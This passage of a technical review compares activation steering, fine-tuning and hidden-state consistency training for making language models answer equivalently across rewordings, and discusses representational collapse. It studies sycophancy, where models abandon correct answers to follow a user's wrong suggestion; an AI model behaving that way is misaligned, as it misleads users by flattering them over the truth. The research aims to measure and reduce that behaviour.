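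Patching isn't a practical remedy, because it requires the reference prompt. Anyone who has that prompt can give it to the model directly and get the reference answer in one run. A usable method has to work from the variant alone, because recovering the plain request from an arbitrary disguised one is impractical, as Irpan and colleagues note.

### Adding an average difference

The simplest such method learns a typical correction from example pairs and adds it to every new prompt. Let $x_i$ be a reference prompt, $\tilde x_i$ its cued version and $h_\ell$ the state at layer $\ell$, usually at the last prompt token. The difference in means over $N$ pairs is

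$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_i) - h_\ell(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

At run time, the state $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the two-number model, Canberra's score is $a$, Sydney's is 0 and the reference state is (2.2, 1). Suppose three wordings of the cue "I think it's Sydney" give the states (−0.8, 3), (0.2, 2) and (1.2, 1). The differences from the reference are (3, −2), (2, −1) and (1, 0), and their mean is (2, −1). A fourth wording then gives (0.1, 2):

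| Strength | State after steering | Probability of Canberra | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 2) | 0.52 | 2.3 |
| 1 | (2.1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (6.1, −1) | 0.998 | 4.4 |

At strength 1, the correction is almost perfect. At strength 3, the answer looks even better, but the state is nearly twice as far from the reference as it was before steering. Steering at strength 1 also affects a prompt that has no cue, raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.90 to 0.985.

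*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes such a vector, built from neutral questions and the same questions with a wrong suggestion added. The vector is applied at the layer and strength that most raise the correct answer's score relative to the suggested answer's on a separate set of questions; the strength may be negative. Because this selection uses the correct answers, the chosen vector could favour them without bringing the state closer to the reference prompt's state.

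The success of steering also depends on which states are used to build the intervention. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only those states, and the success rate changed substantially in three models. The best states came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. That supports using the state at the last prompt token instead of an average over the whole prompt.

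### Shifting the parts that predict inconsistency

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, adapted this idea to paraphrased instructions, where no wording serves as the reference. They worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat:

1. GPT-4 wrote 30 versions of each task's instruction, 24 for building the correction and 6 for testing. The researchers paired versions for the same item and labelled a pair consistent if the model answered both alike.
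2. For every attention head and feed-forward step, they recorded the output at the last token of both prompts. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these two outputs whether the pair was consistent.
3. They selected the components whose classifiers did best on held-out pairs.
4. For each selected component, they subtracted the mean output on all prompts from the mean on prompts in consistent pairs. At run time, they added five times this difference to the component's output.

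Half of the 500 pairs were consistent, so the difference in step 4 is roughly half the difference in means between the consistent and inconsistent groups. Early layers predicted consistency no better than chance, and the useful components were in layers 11 to 32.

The method assumes that a component that predicts inconsistency also causes it, but the component's output could instead reflect a difference that arose elsewhere. Random controls offer some support for the choice of components. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the method raised accuracy from 67.2% to 68.6%. Shifting random components lowered it to 61.5%, and shifting the selected components in random directions lowered it to 64.5%.

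Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LF-Steering*, argue that each component mixes unrelated features, so shifting it has unwanted effects. They chose one layer by the same classifier test, then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It converts 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They collected 500 pairs in which the model answered one wording $u$ correctly and another wording $v$ wrongly. With $z_i$ for the activity of feature $i$, they computed

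$$g_i = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{(u,v)} \lvert z_i(u) - z_i(v)\rvert$$

If $g_i$ exceeds 0.1 and the feature is active on a new prompt, LF-Steering adds $20\,g_i$ to it.

Because of the absolute value, every shift is upward. A feature with an activity of 2 on correct wordings and 1 on wrong ones gets the same boost as one with the reverse pattern. LF-Steering therefore amplifies features that vary with the wording, but it doesn't specifically move the state toward that of the correct wording.

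Both papers used the same model and tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the first three rows, the second number is the standard deviation across instructions, so lower is better. In the last two rows, the number in brackets is the average similarity of answers across phrasings, so higher is better.

| Task | Original model | Difference in means | Selected components | LF-Steering | Fine-tuning |
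|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 53.9 ± 9.6 | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 81.8 ± 3.9 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 90.1 ± 3.1 | 91.4 ± 1.9 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 68.4 ± 4.8 | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 68.4 ± 4.4 | 80.1 ± 2.4 |
| PopQA, sport | 50.8 (0.79) | 53.8 (0.79) | 53.2 (0.80) | 64.4 (0.78) | 74.0 (0.95) |
| PopQA, capitals | 73.3 (0.73) | 75.0 (0.81) | 74.4 (0.77) | 75.2 (0.83) | 70.9 (0.91) |

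Fine-tuning on 500 examples with paraphrased instructions was more accurate than any steering method on four of the five tasks, by more than 9 points on three of them. On capitals, it made answers more consistent but less accurate. LF-Steering gained 13.6 points on sport questions but did not make answers more consistent.

LF-Steering's 20-point gain on BoolQ may have little to do with wording. The original model scored below 50% on yes/no questions, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable or all gave the same answer. One of the main features that LF-Steering boosts on this task responds to phrases such as "Respond with 'yes' or 'no'", so the boost may mostly make the model follow the required format. Steering a random layer also produced more than half of the full gain, raising accuracy to 58.4%.

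Averaging over many pairs seems necessary. Yang, Li and colleagues also tried a vector from a single random pair, which cut accuracy on MRPC from 67.2% to 49.5% and more than tripled the standard deviation.

### When variants err in opposite directions

An average correction contains only what the individual corrections have in common. Suppose a user wrongly suggests Sydney as Australia's capital, moving the state from (2.2, 1) to (−0.8, 3). Another user wrongly suggests Canberra as Australia's largest city, moving the state from (−2.2, 1) to (0.8, 3). The two corrections are (3, −2) and (−3, −2), and their average is (0, −2). Adding this average restores $b$ in both cases but leaves $a$ unchanged, so both answers remain wrong. Such a vector could still help in an earlier layer, if $b$ indicates at that layer that the user has an opinion and later layers use $b$ to change $a$.

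Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found this problem with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A model should judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, however believable it is. They subtracted the model's mean state on wrong judgements from its mean state on correct ones to get a steering vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding this vector improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. No fixed steering strength improved the ratio of accuracy to bias that they were trying to maximise.

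K-CAST instead chooses the sign separately for each prompt. It finds the labelled training arguments whose states are most similar to the new argument's state, and takes a majority vote of their labels to predict whether the new argument is valid. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. However, the model's task is also to decide whether the argument is valid, so K-CAST detects the correct answer in the state and pushes the output toward it. This suggests that the state contains information the model doesn't use, but the method requires labelled examples of the same task. In Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST reduced bias slightly and left accuracy at 85.3%.

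### Strength and side effects

According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the output incoherent. Yang, Chen and colleagues found a fairly wide usable range on SST2. Accuracy was 89.9% at strengths 1, 3 and 5, but at 9 it fell to 83.5%, below the original model's 85.7%. Accuracy also declined when they shifted 35 or more components.

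Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *AXBENCH*, but on a different task, which was to make a model include a given concept in its responses. They tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models and scored responses from 0 to 2, combining ratings for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Prompting averaged 0.894 and LoRA fine-tuning 0.615, while steering averaged 0.239 with difference in means and 0.165 with sparse autoencoders. For every steering method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction.

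Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it steered poorly. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept didn't improve steering. Both results weaken the case for choosing components by how well they predict inconsistency.

A broader evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), confirms that side effects remain a problem. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures ranging from mathematics to social bias. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing greater side effects overall. The next table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, again on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a newer method that computes its correction from the state.

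| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Steering with difference in means did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency when the instructions were in languages other than English, but the gain in the concept was the same.

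Making a model mention an unrelated concept is probably a bigger change than undoing the effect of a cue, so steering for consistency may do less damage. Two studies, one by Yang, Chen and colleagues and one by Yang, Li and colleagues, found almost no change on two other classification tasks and two summarisation tasks, but they didn't test safety or mathematics. However, Valentino and colleagues found that a vector that cut Gemma 2 9B's bias on syllogisms from 8.5 to 1.9 points also lowered its accuracy on another logic test from 62.2% to 52.2%. The vector increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9% in English and 12% in Chinese.

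### Computing the correction from the state

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's states while it writes a response. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a constant vector adds the same amount everywhere. They replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the state $h_t$ at each token:

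$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h_t + c)\,z$$

The vector $z$ sets the direction of the correction, while $w$ and $c$ determine its strength. Training adjusts only these three, minimising the squared distance between the steered states and the states the model has when the instruction is in the prompt. The method therefore resembles ACT, but it trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. A-PSR applies such a correction at every layer.

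In Llama-3.2-3B, steering with constant vectors at a single layer left that layer's state farther from the instructed state than no steering did, though the gap narrowed somewhat in later layers. From layer 10 onward, A-PSR produced states closer to the instructed states than the states from differently worded instructions for the same trait were to one another. A-PSR also outscored prompting on behaviour when Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward personality traits, with coherence held at the level of prompting. It scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting.

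State matching did worse on instructions about format. Phi-3-mini followed 48.8% of them with the version of A-PSR trained to match states, 69.0% with a version trained on response text, and 72.5% with the instruction in the prompt. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the distance between states, so a correction along one direction per layer is probably too simple.

The same approach could in principle steer a variant's state toward its reference prompt's state, though Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test this. It compares states on the tokens of a response, and those tokens are the same after either prompt. So it could avoid ACT's problem with paraphrases, whose words don't line up with the reference prompt's.

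### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Steering takes little compute to set up. Yang, Chen and colleagues used 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours per task for steering and 1.7 to 2.8 for fine-tuning, which is a 12- to 23-fold difference but a saving of less than three GPU hours per task. LF-Steering also requires a sparse autoencoder, which its developers trained on 850,000 texts using eight GPUs, although one autoencoder can serve many tasks.

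A developer can switch a steering vector off or change its strength for each request. This is a smaller advantage over LoRA than over full fine-tuning, because removing LoRA's adapters also restores the original model. Steering requires access to the model's internal states at run time, so people who use a model only through its provider's text interface can't apply it themselves.

Valentino and colleagues built a steering vector with their original instruction, and in Llama 3.2 1B it was about as effective overall with paraphrased instructions. But steering seems to add little after fine-tuning. When Yang, Chen and colleagues steered models they had already fine-tuned on paraphrased instructions, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 91.5% on SST2 and stayed at 81.8% on BoolQ.

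## Whether training for equal answers also makes internal states converge

Steering added almost nothing to the models that Yang, Chen and colleagues had already fine-tuned on paraphrased instructions. Fine-tuning may have brought the states for different phrasings together, leaving little to correct, or it may have taught the later layers to give the same answer while the states remained as far apart as before. Looking only at the answers can't distinguish these explanations.

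Let $s_\ell(\theta)$ be the average similarity, at layer $\ell$ and a chosen position, between the states that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for two variants of a request. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the weights after training on outputs alone, and $\theta_{\text{ctl}}$ the weights after a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning that doesn't reward agreement. Output training makes the states converge at layer $\ell$ if

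$$s_\ell(\theta_{\text{out}}) > s_\ell(\theta_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s_\ell(\theta_{\text{out}}) > s_\ell(\theta_{\text{ctl}})$$

The second condition is included because any fine-tuning changes the internal states. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models before and after ordinary fine-tuning and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

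Convergence can only be a matter of degree, because different prompts almost surely produce different states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this assuming exact numbers, whereas computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to output probabilities.

### One answer from two states

Suppose a middle layer produces the state (2, 0) for the reference prompt and (0, 2) for a paraphrase. The next layer uses the first number as Canberra's score, and Sydney's score is 0, so the probability of Canberra is 0.88 for the reference prompt and 0.50 for the paraphrase. If training changes the next layer to add the two numbers, Canberra gets a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88 for both prompts, even though the middle layer's states are still (2, 0) and (0, 2).

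Sadanandan and Behzadan showed that this can happen in a real model. In one version of their training on X-ray questions, they put adapters only in layers 25 to 33 of MedGemma-4B. After training, rewording the question didn't change the model's answer on any of the 355 validation items. Adapters can't affect earlier layers, so the states in layers 0 to 24 must be the same as before training. For one pair of questions, a feature in layer 17 had an activity of 0 under one wording and 268 under the other, and training only the late layers would leave that difference unchanged.

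Adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced the gap in log-odds between wordings by 86%, compared with 63% for adapters in the late layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret a smaller gap in these outputs as a sign of more stable internal representations, but they did not measure the distance between internal states after training.

Internal states and answers are only loosely linked, even without consistency training. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used five wordings to ask Llama-3.2-3B to count repeated tokens, and decoded the top-ranked number from the state entering layer 26. Two wordings led to the correct answer, 10, but the decoded number was 10 for one and 8 for the other. With the original wording, the decoded number was also 10, but the model answered 14. A single decoded number leaves out most of the information in a state, so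 the two states that decoded to 10 may still have differed in ways that affected the answer.

### Closer final states after Flip-Flop Consistency

The main evidence for convergence comes from Hejabi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Flip-Flop Consistency, a method that compares only outputs. For each item, they computed the cosine similarity between the last layer's states just before the answer for every pair of templates, then averaged the results. The similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, and by 0.040 on average over all 11. Some of the results are below, with the change in observed agreement for comparison.

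| Dataset | Similarity of states | Change | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.805 → 0.975 | +0.170 | +8.4 points |
| COPA | 0.881 → 0.957 | +0.076 | +9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 0.873 → 0.929 | +0.056 | +26.1 |
| RTE | 0.947 → 0.988 | +0.040 | +8.3 |
| ANLI R1 | 0.879 → 0.897 | +0.019 | +26.6 |
| ANLI R3 | 0.884 → 0.887 | +0.003 | +15.8 |
| CB | 0.895 → 0.874 | −0.021 | +3.5 |

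WinoGrande accounts for more than a third of the total increase in similarity, and the average increase without it is 0.027. Across all eleven datasets, gains in similarity are almost uncorrelated with gains in agreement (about 0.04). On ANLI R3, agreement rose by nearly 16 points while the internal states hardly changed.

One possible reason is that some templates use different words for the same label. The final states then have to differ even when the answers agree, because the last layer's state directly determines the next token. This also makes the last layer the least informative place to look for convergence. When templates share their answer words, training the model to produce the same word almost has to bring the final states closer in the directions that set that word's score. Greater similarity in the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model processes the prompts more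 alike in earlier layers.

Hejabi and colleagues conclude that the method generally maps equivalent prompts to more similar internal states, "rather than only increasing output-level agreement". They did find more similar states in the last layer, but they compared the trained model only with the original one, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks might have produced the same increase. Measuring the states of the model they trained on the majority-label loss alone would have shown whether the divergence terms contributed to it.

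### Rising distances during BCT

Irpan and colleagues tested whether ACT is "just BCT in disguise" by training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method and tracking both losses during both runs. The distance between internal states rose during BCT, and ACT barely reduced BCT's cross-entropy. This suggests the methods teach the model different things, since otherwise each should lower the other's loss. Both runs made the model resist wrong suggestions about equally well, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the result.

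The rise seems to contradict Hejabi and colleagues' finding, but it may not mean that the two variants moved apart. ACT's loss compares the cued state in the model being trained with the reference state in the original model. Irpan and colleagues appear to have tracked this same quantity during BCT. With $h$ for the reference state and $\tilde h$ for the cued state, the difference splits into two parts:

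$$\tilde h^{\theta} - h^{\theta_0} = \big(\tilde h^{\theta} - h^{\theta}\big) + \big(h^{\theta} - h^{\theta_0}\big)$$

The first part is the gap between the two prompts in the trained model, which measures convergence. The second is how far training has moved the reference state. In the earlier two-number model, the reference state was (2.2, 1) and the cued state was (−0.8, 3), a squared distance of 13. Suppose BCT moves them to (2.2, 6) and (2.2, 6.5). The squared distance between the variants falls to 0.25, but the squared distance from the cued state to the original reference state rises to about 30. The distance to a fixed target is therefore a poor measure of whether output training brings two variants together, although a fixed target is a sensible choice for a training loss.

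ACT's small effect on cross-entropy could also result from how the loss is averaged. The average covers every token of the recorded response, and most of those tokens may be about equally probable with or without the cue, so a model could stop following the cue while its average loss barely changes. Still, the two runs clearly changed the model in different ways, which is all Irpan and colleagues conclude from them.

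### Gautam and colleagues' mechanism study

Gautam and colleagues repeated the tracking on Gemma 3 4B with four methods and two random seeds. ACT matches the residual stream, MLPCT matches the MLP's vectors, and AttCT matches the attention weights. Training with any of these three also lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mainly lowered BCT's own loss. The target was again the original model's reference state.

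They then measured the direction each method moved the model's states. For 300 MMLU prompts, they subtracted the original model's state at the last prompt token from the trained model's state on the same prompt, and averaged the differences. At layer 13, the directions for the three hidden-state methods had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. The similarity between BCT's direction and the other three was near zero at that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output at layer 28.

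Two controls make the first result convincing. One was a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Its direction was much less similar to the other three, so not all fine-tuning produces the shared direction. The other was a random vector scaled to the same length as the real shifts, to rule out an effect of size alone. These vectors have 2,560 entries, so two random ones typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and 0.75 is far beyond chance.

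The BCT result is much weaker evidence, because BCT hardly worked on this model. In Gautam and colleagues' own tests, the effect of a user's suggestion on held-out questions fell from 43.6 points to 41.8 after BCT, and to 2.1 after ACT. On MMLU, it rose slightly after BCT, from 52.0 to 52.4. Because the BCT run didn't make the answers equal, it can't show how equal answers affect internal states. The different direction might be characteristic of BCT, or it might just result from a training run that had almost no effect.

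Gautam and colleagues also tested whether the changes act through the residual stream. They added each method's direction at one point in the original model, recorded the shift this caused in the residual stream at a later layer, and then ran the model again with that shift subtracted. This removed essentially the whole effect for all four methods, which they take as evidence that BCT uses the same substrate as the others. However, later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so restoring its original value almost has to restore the original answer, and nearly any intervention would pass this test.

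In the last test, Gautam and colleagues copied a single residual-stream state from the ACT model into the original model at layer 26. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain, but the test covered only prompts where a hidden-state method led to the correct answer and the original model followed the user. Accuracy on those prompts was 0% before training and 100% after by construction, so the copied state corrected 78% of them. The paper calls this a mid-layer state, although the model has 34 layers and the best results came from layers 22 to 32. Scott and colleagues found that copying a late state tends to carry the answer with it even between prompts with different meanings, so the 78% shows that ACT has mostly settled the answer by layer 26, but not how close the cued and reference states are.

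Copying states from the BCT model improved results only marginally. The prompts were chosen because the hidden-state methods succeeded on them, so the BCT model may often have answered them incorrectly, in which case copying its states could hardly have helped.

### Why the results differ

| | Hejabi and colleagues | Irpan and colleagues | Gautam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | Templates for the same item | Wrong suggestion added | Wrong suggestion added |
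| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Layers | Last | All | All |
| Position | Just before the answer | Shared suffix of the prompt | Shared tokens of the prompt |
| Measure | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Each method's own loss |
| Compared with | The other variants, same weights | Reference state, original weights | Reference state, original weights |
| Did output training work? | Yes, on most datasets | Yes | Hardly |
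| Result of output training | States closer | Distance rises | Little effect on hidden-state losses |

The choice of comparison state is probably the most important difference, because it alone could reverse the sign of the result. The measure matters too, since only squared distance depends on vector length. Position could also matter, because Hejabi and colleagues measured the state where their loss acts most strongly, while BCT's loss applies to the response and the other two studies measured the prompt. The choice of layers may matter less than it seems to, because late layers contribute most of an average of squared distances. The type of variant could also affect the result, but no study has tried both types with the same method and measure.

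The studies don't really contradict each other, because output training can bring final states closer at the answer position while the whole set of states drifts away from where it started. None of the three measured whether the variants converge in the middle layers.

The effect of a cue is easiest to detect in the middle layers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined states at the last prompt token in five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for a direction that separates prompts where the model gave in to a cue from prompts where it resisted. The direction separated them best 55% to 74% of the way through the layers. In four of the five model families, the pretrained model gave in at most 4% as often as the instruction-tuned one, and its states carried a weaker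 trace of the cue. Ordinary tuning can therefore make a model's states more responsive to a cue, which is another reason to include a fine-tuning control.

The best-controlled evidence for convergence comes from translation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, trained models of about 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, some of which mixed English with another language, and rewarded only correct answers. They compared hidden states across languages in every layer, at a marker token identical in both versions, and report stronger alignment than in models trained on the same content with the languages kept apart. Training on outputs can therefore apparently align states more than matched fine-tuning does. But the reward didn't favour agreement between versions, and the mixed questions may have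 aligned the languages by putting them side by side. The gain in accuracy was also small. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 35.9% on Korean medical questions, against 35.0% when trained with separate languages.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would train four copies of one model on the same human-checked paraphrases for the same number of steps, with adapters in every layer. The first copy would train with an output loss, the second with a hidden-state loss, and the third with both. The fourth, the control, would learn to reproduce the original model's response to each variant, so its loss would not reward agreement between answers. The comparison is informative only if the first copy becomes clearly more consistent than the control on held-out questions.

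The states to compare are those at the last prompt token and at each token of a fixed response, since those tokens are the same after either wording. Both states should come from the same trained copy. At each layer, a useful measure is the ratio

$$r_\ell = \frac{\text{average distance between variants of one question}}{\text{average distance between different questions with the same answer}}$$

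Longer vectors increase both distances, and a general collapse shrinks both, so neither would look like convergence. Using questions with the same answer in the denominator also removes similarity that comes only from being about to produce the same word. Output training has made the variants converge at layer $\ell$ if the ratio $r_\ell$ is lower in the first copy than in both the original model and the control.

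One similarity measure isn't enough to show that internal states have converged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared states before and after ordinary fine-tuning and found that their cosine similarity stayed above 0.96, while the similarity of the sparse-autoencoder features computed from them fell as low as 0.557. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among many items in two sets of states. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that CKA doesn't change if one set is rotated or rescaled. Two wordings could therefore have a perfect CKA score even if their states point in quite different directions, and later layers might treat those states differently.

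The causal test is to copy states from the trained model into the original one at layer $\ell$, at every position. With adapters, this only requires switching off those above layer $\ell$. If the answers to different wordings still agree with only the lower half of the adapters on, training has corrected the states by the middle of the model. If they agree only when the top adapters are on, the later layers are mapping different states to one answer. The original upper layers might not work properly on states that training has moved for unrelated reasons, and the control copy gives an idea of how often that happens.

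Most of the tools for this experiment already exist. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used CKA, cosine similarity and activation patching to compare the same 100 queries layer by layer under different system prompts. The experiment would need more than one family of models, because models differ in which layers represent paraphrases similarly, even without consistency training. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, the effect of a prompt was stable across rewordings in nearly all layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, but mainly in the deeper layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that also accepts images.

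## Collapse and lost sensitivity to real differences

A model can make its states for two wordings more similar by making all its states more similar. In representational collapse, prompts with different correct responses produce nearly the same internal state, and the later layers can no longer distinguish them. A model can also lose a single distinction while handling everything else normally. For instance, it may treat "Which of these drugs are safe?" and "Which of these drugs are not safe?" as the same question.

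### One state for every prompt

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the state that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for prompt $x$. A loss that rewards only closeness is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_\theta(x')\rVert^2$$

where the average runs over pairs of variants. A squared distance is never below 0. If the model maps every prompt to the same vector $c$, all the distances are 0 and the loss is as low as it can go. The model would then start every answer with the same probabilities, whether the prompt was a question about Australia or a request for a poem. Losses on outputs have the same flaw. Sadanandan and Behzadan's model collapsed when they trained it for consistency alone, and adding a term for correct answers prevented this.

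The loss can also keep falling while a model gets worse. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained one network on images and another on their labels to place each image's vector near its label's vector, with both sets of vectors free to move. On handwritten digits and on small photographs, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling and the label vectors moved closer together.

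In a simplified mathematical model, classes collapse together only when the network can't match some examples to their labels. Even a small share of such examples slowly pulls the classes together after the early gains. Faulty paraphrases might have the same effect in consistency training, because each one pulls together two questions with different answers.

### Remedies from image recognition

Researchers who train image networks without labels met this problem years ago, because their losses reward similar vectors for two altered copies of one picture. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, used a method called SimSiam. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the vectors for the two copies, and let $q$ be a small extra network, the predictor. The loss is

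$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\cos\big(q(z_1),\,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac12\cos\big(q(z_2),\,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat a vector as a constant. A classifier built on vectors learned with stop-gradient correctly identified 67.7% of test images among 1,000 categories. Without stop-gradient, the vectors collapsed and accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

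Accuracy was also 0.1% with the stop-gradient but no predictor. The two halves of the loss then push the weights in the same direction as the ordinary loss but half as hard, so a stop-gradient alone only slows the collapse. Even with a predictor, the collapsed solution has the lowest loss. According to Yao and colleagues, the stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, and training can still occasionally collapse in long runs.

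Taking the target from a frozen copy of the original model gives stronger protection against collapse. Suppose the original states for two reference prompts are (2.2, 1) and (−2.2, 1). A model that gives both cued prompts the same state has its lowest loss at the midpoint, (0, 1), where the average squared distance to the targets is 4.84. A model that gives them different states can reach a loss of 0. In general, the lowest loss for a collapsed model equals the variance of the original states, so collapse does not minimize the loss when those states differ.

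Another remedy is to push unrelated examples apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed the contrastive loss, which Yan and colleagues later applied to instructions. They proved that with very many random negative examples, the loss rewards two properties. Alignment means that variants have nearby vectors, and uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over all directions. For vectors $f(x)$ of length 1, they measure uniformity by

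$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

with $x$ and $y$ drawn at random. This is 0 when all the vectors coincide and falls as they spread out. Applied to prompts, random negatives would also push apart different questions that happen to deserve the same answer.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, avoid negative examples and put conditions on a whole batch. Let $S_j$ be the standard deviation of entry $j$ over the batch, $C_{ij}$ the covariance of entries $i$ and $j$, and $d$ the number of entries. Two terms join the distance between variants:

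$$v = \frac1d\sum_j \max(0,\,1-S_j), \qquad c = \frac1d\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The variance term $v$ penalises any entry that barely varies between examples. It uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance fades to zero near a collapse and would be too weak to counter it. The covariance term $c$ prevents all the entries from carrying the same information even when each one varies.

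Suppose a model gives all paraphrases of each question the same state, so closeness is perfect, and consider four questions with different answers. Lower is better in every column. The last column uses $t = 2$ on states scaled to length 1.

| States of the four questions | Variance term | Covariance term | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two at (1, 1), two at (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 | −0.69 |
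| One each at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1.35 |

In the second row, the model has merged the questions into two groups. The covariance term and the uniformity loss detect this, but the variance term doesn't.

The simplest remedy is an ordinary task loss. If two answers are equally common, a model that gives every prompt the same probabilities has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69 nats, and it can lower that loss only by distinguishing between prompts.

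### What the language-model methods rely on

| Method | Protection against total collapse |
|---|---|
| BCT | Recorded responses from the original model |
| ACT, MLPCT and AttCT | States or attention weights from the original model |
| OPCT | A scoring copy that reads the reference prompt and stays fixed during each step |
| Swarm distillation | Targets that stay fixed during each step, small adapters and early stopping |
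| Flip-Flop Consistency | Majority labels, and labelled validation data for choosing the final version |
| Contrastive instruction tuning | Inputs with different answers, and correct answers |
| Qiang and colleagues, Yadla, Sadanandan and Behzadan | A task loss alongside the consistency term |

Methods that use the original model's responses or states are the least likely to collapse completely. Swarm distillation is more vulnerable because each template serves in turn as teacher and student, with no predictor between them. Chen and He's argument implies that, without a predictor, fixing the target during each step should do little to prevent collapse, which may be why Zhou and colleagues needed early stopping. Flip-Flop Consistency relies on varied majority labels to avoid collapse, but the majority labels on WiC were not varied.

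None of these methods uses variance or covariance terms, although a developer could add them to any loss on hidden states.

### Losing one distinction

If a classifier merges two of ten equally common classes, its accuracy drops by about 10 points, which is hard to miss. Requests to a language model differ in far more than ten ways, so losing one distinction may lower accuracy much less. If 2% of test questions contain a "not" that reverses the answer, a model that ignores the word loses at most 2 points of accuracy, and gains elsewhere could easily hide the loss.

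These remedies protect much less against lost sensitivity than against collapse. A frozen target preserves distinctions between reference prompts, but a model that learns to ignore text in front of a question might also ignore "Give distances in miles." Negative examples protect only the differences they contain. Variance terms require the states to vary, but variation that reflects the topic satisfies them as well as variation that reflects a negation. A task loss helps only if the model needs the distinction to get the training answers right.

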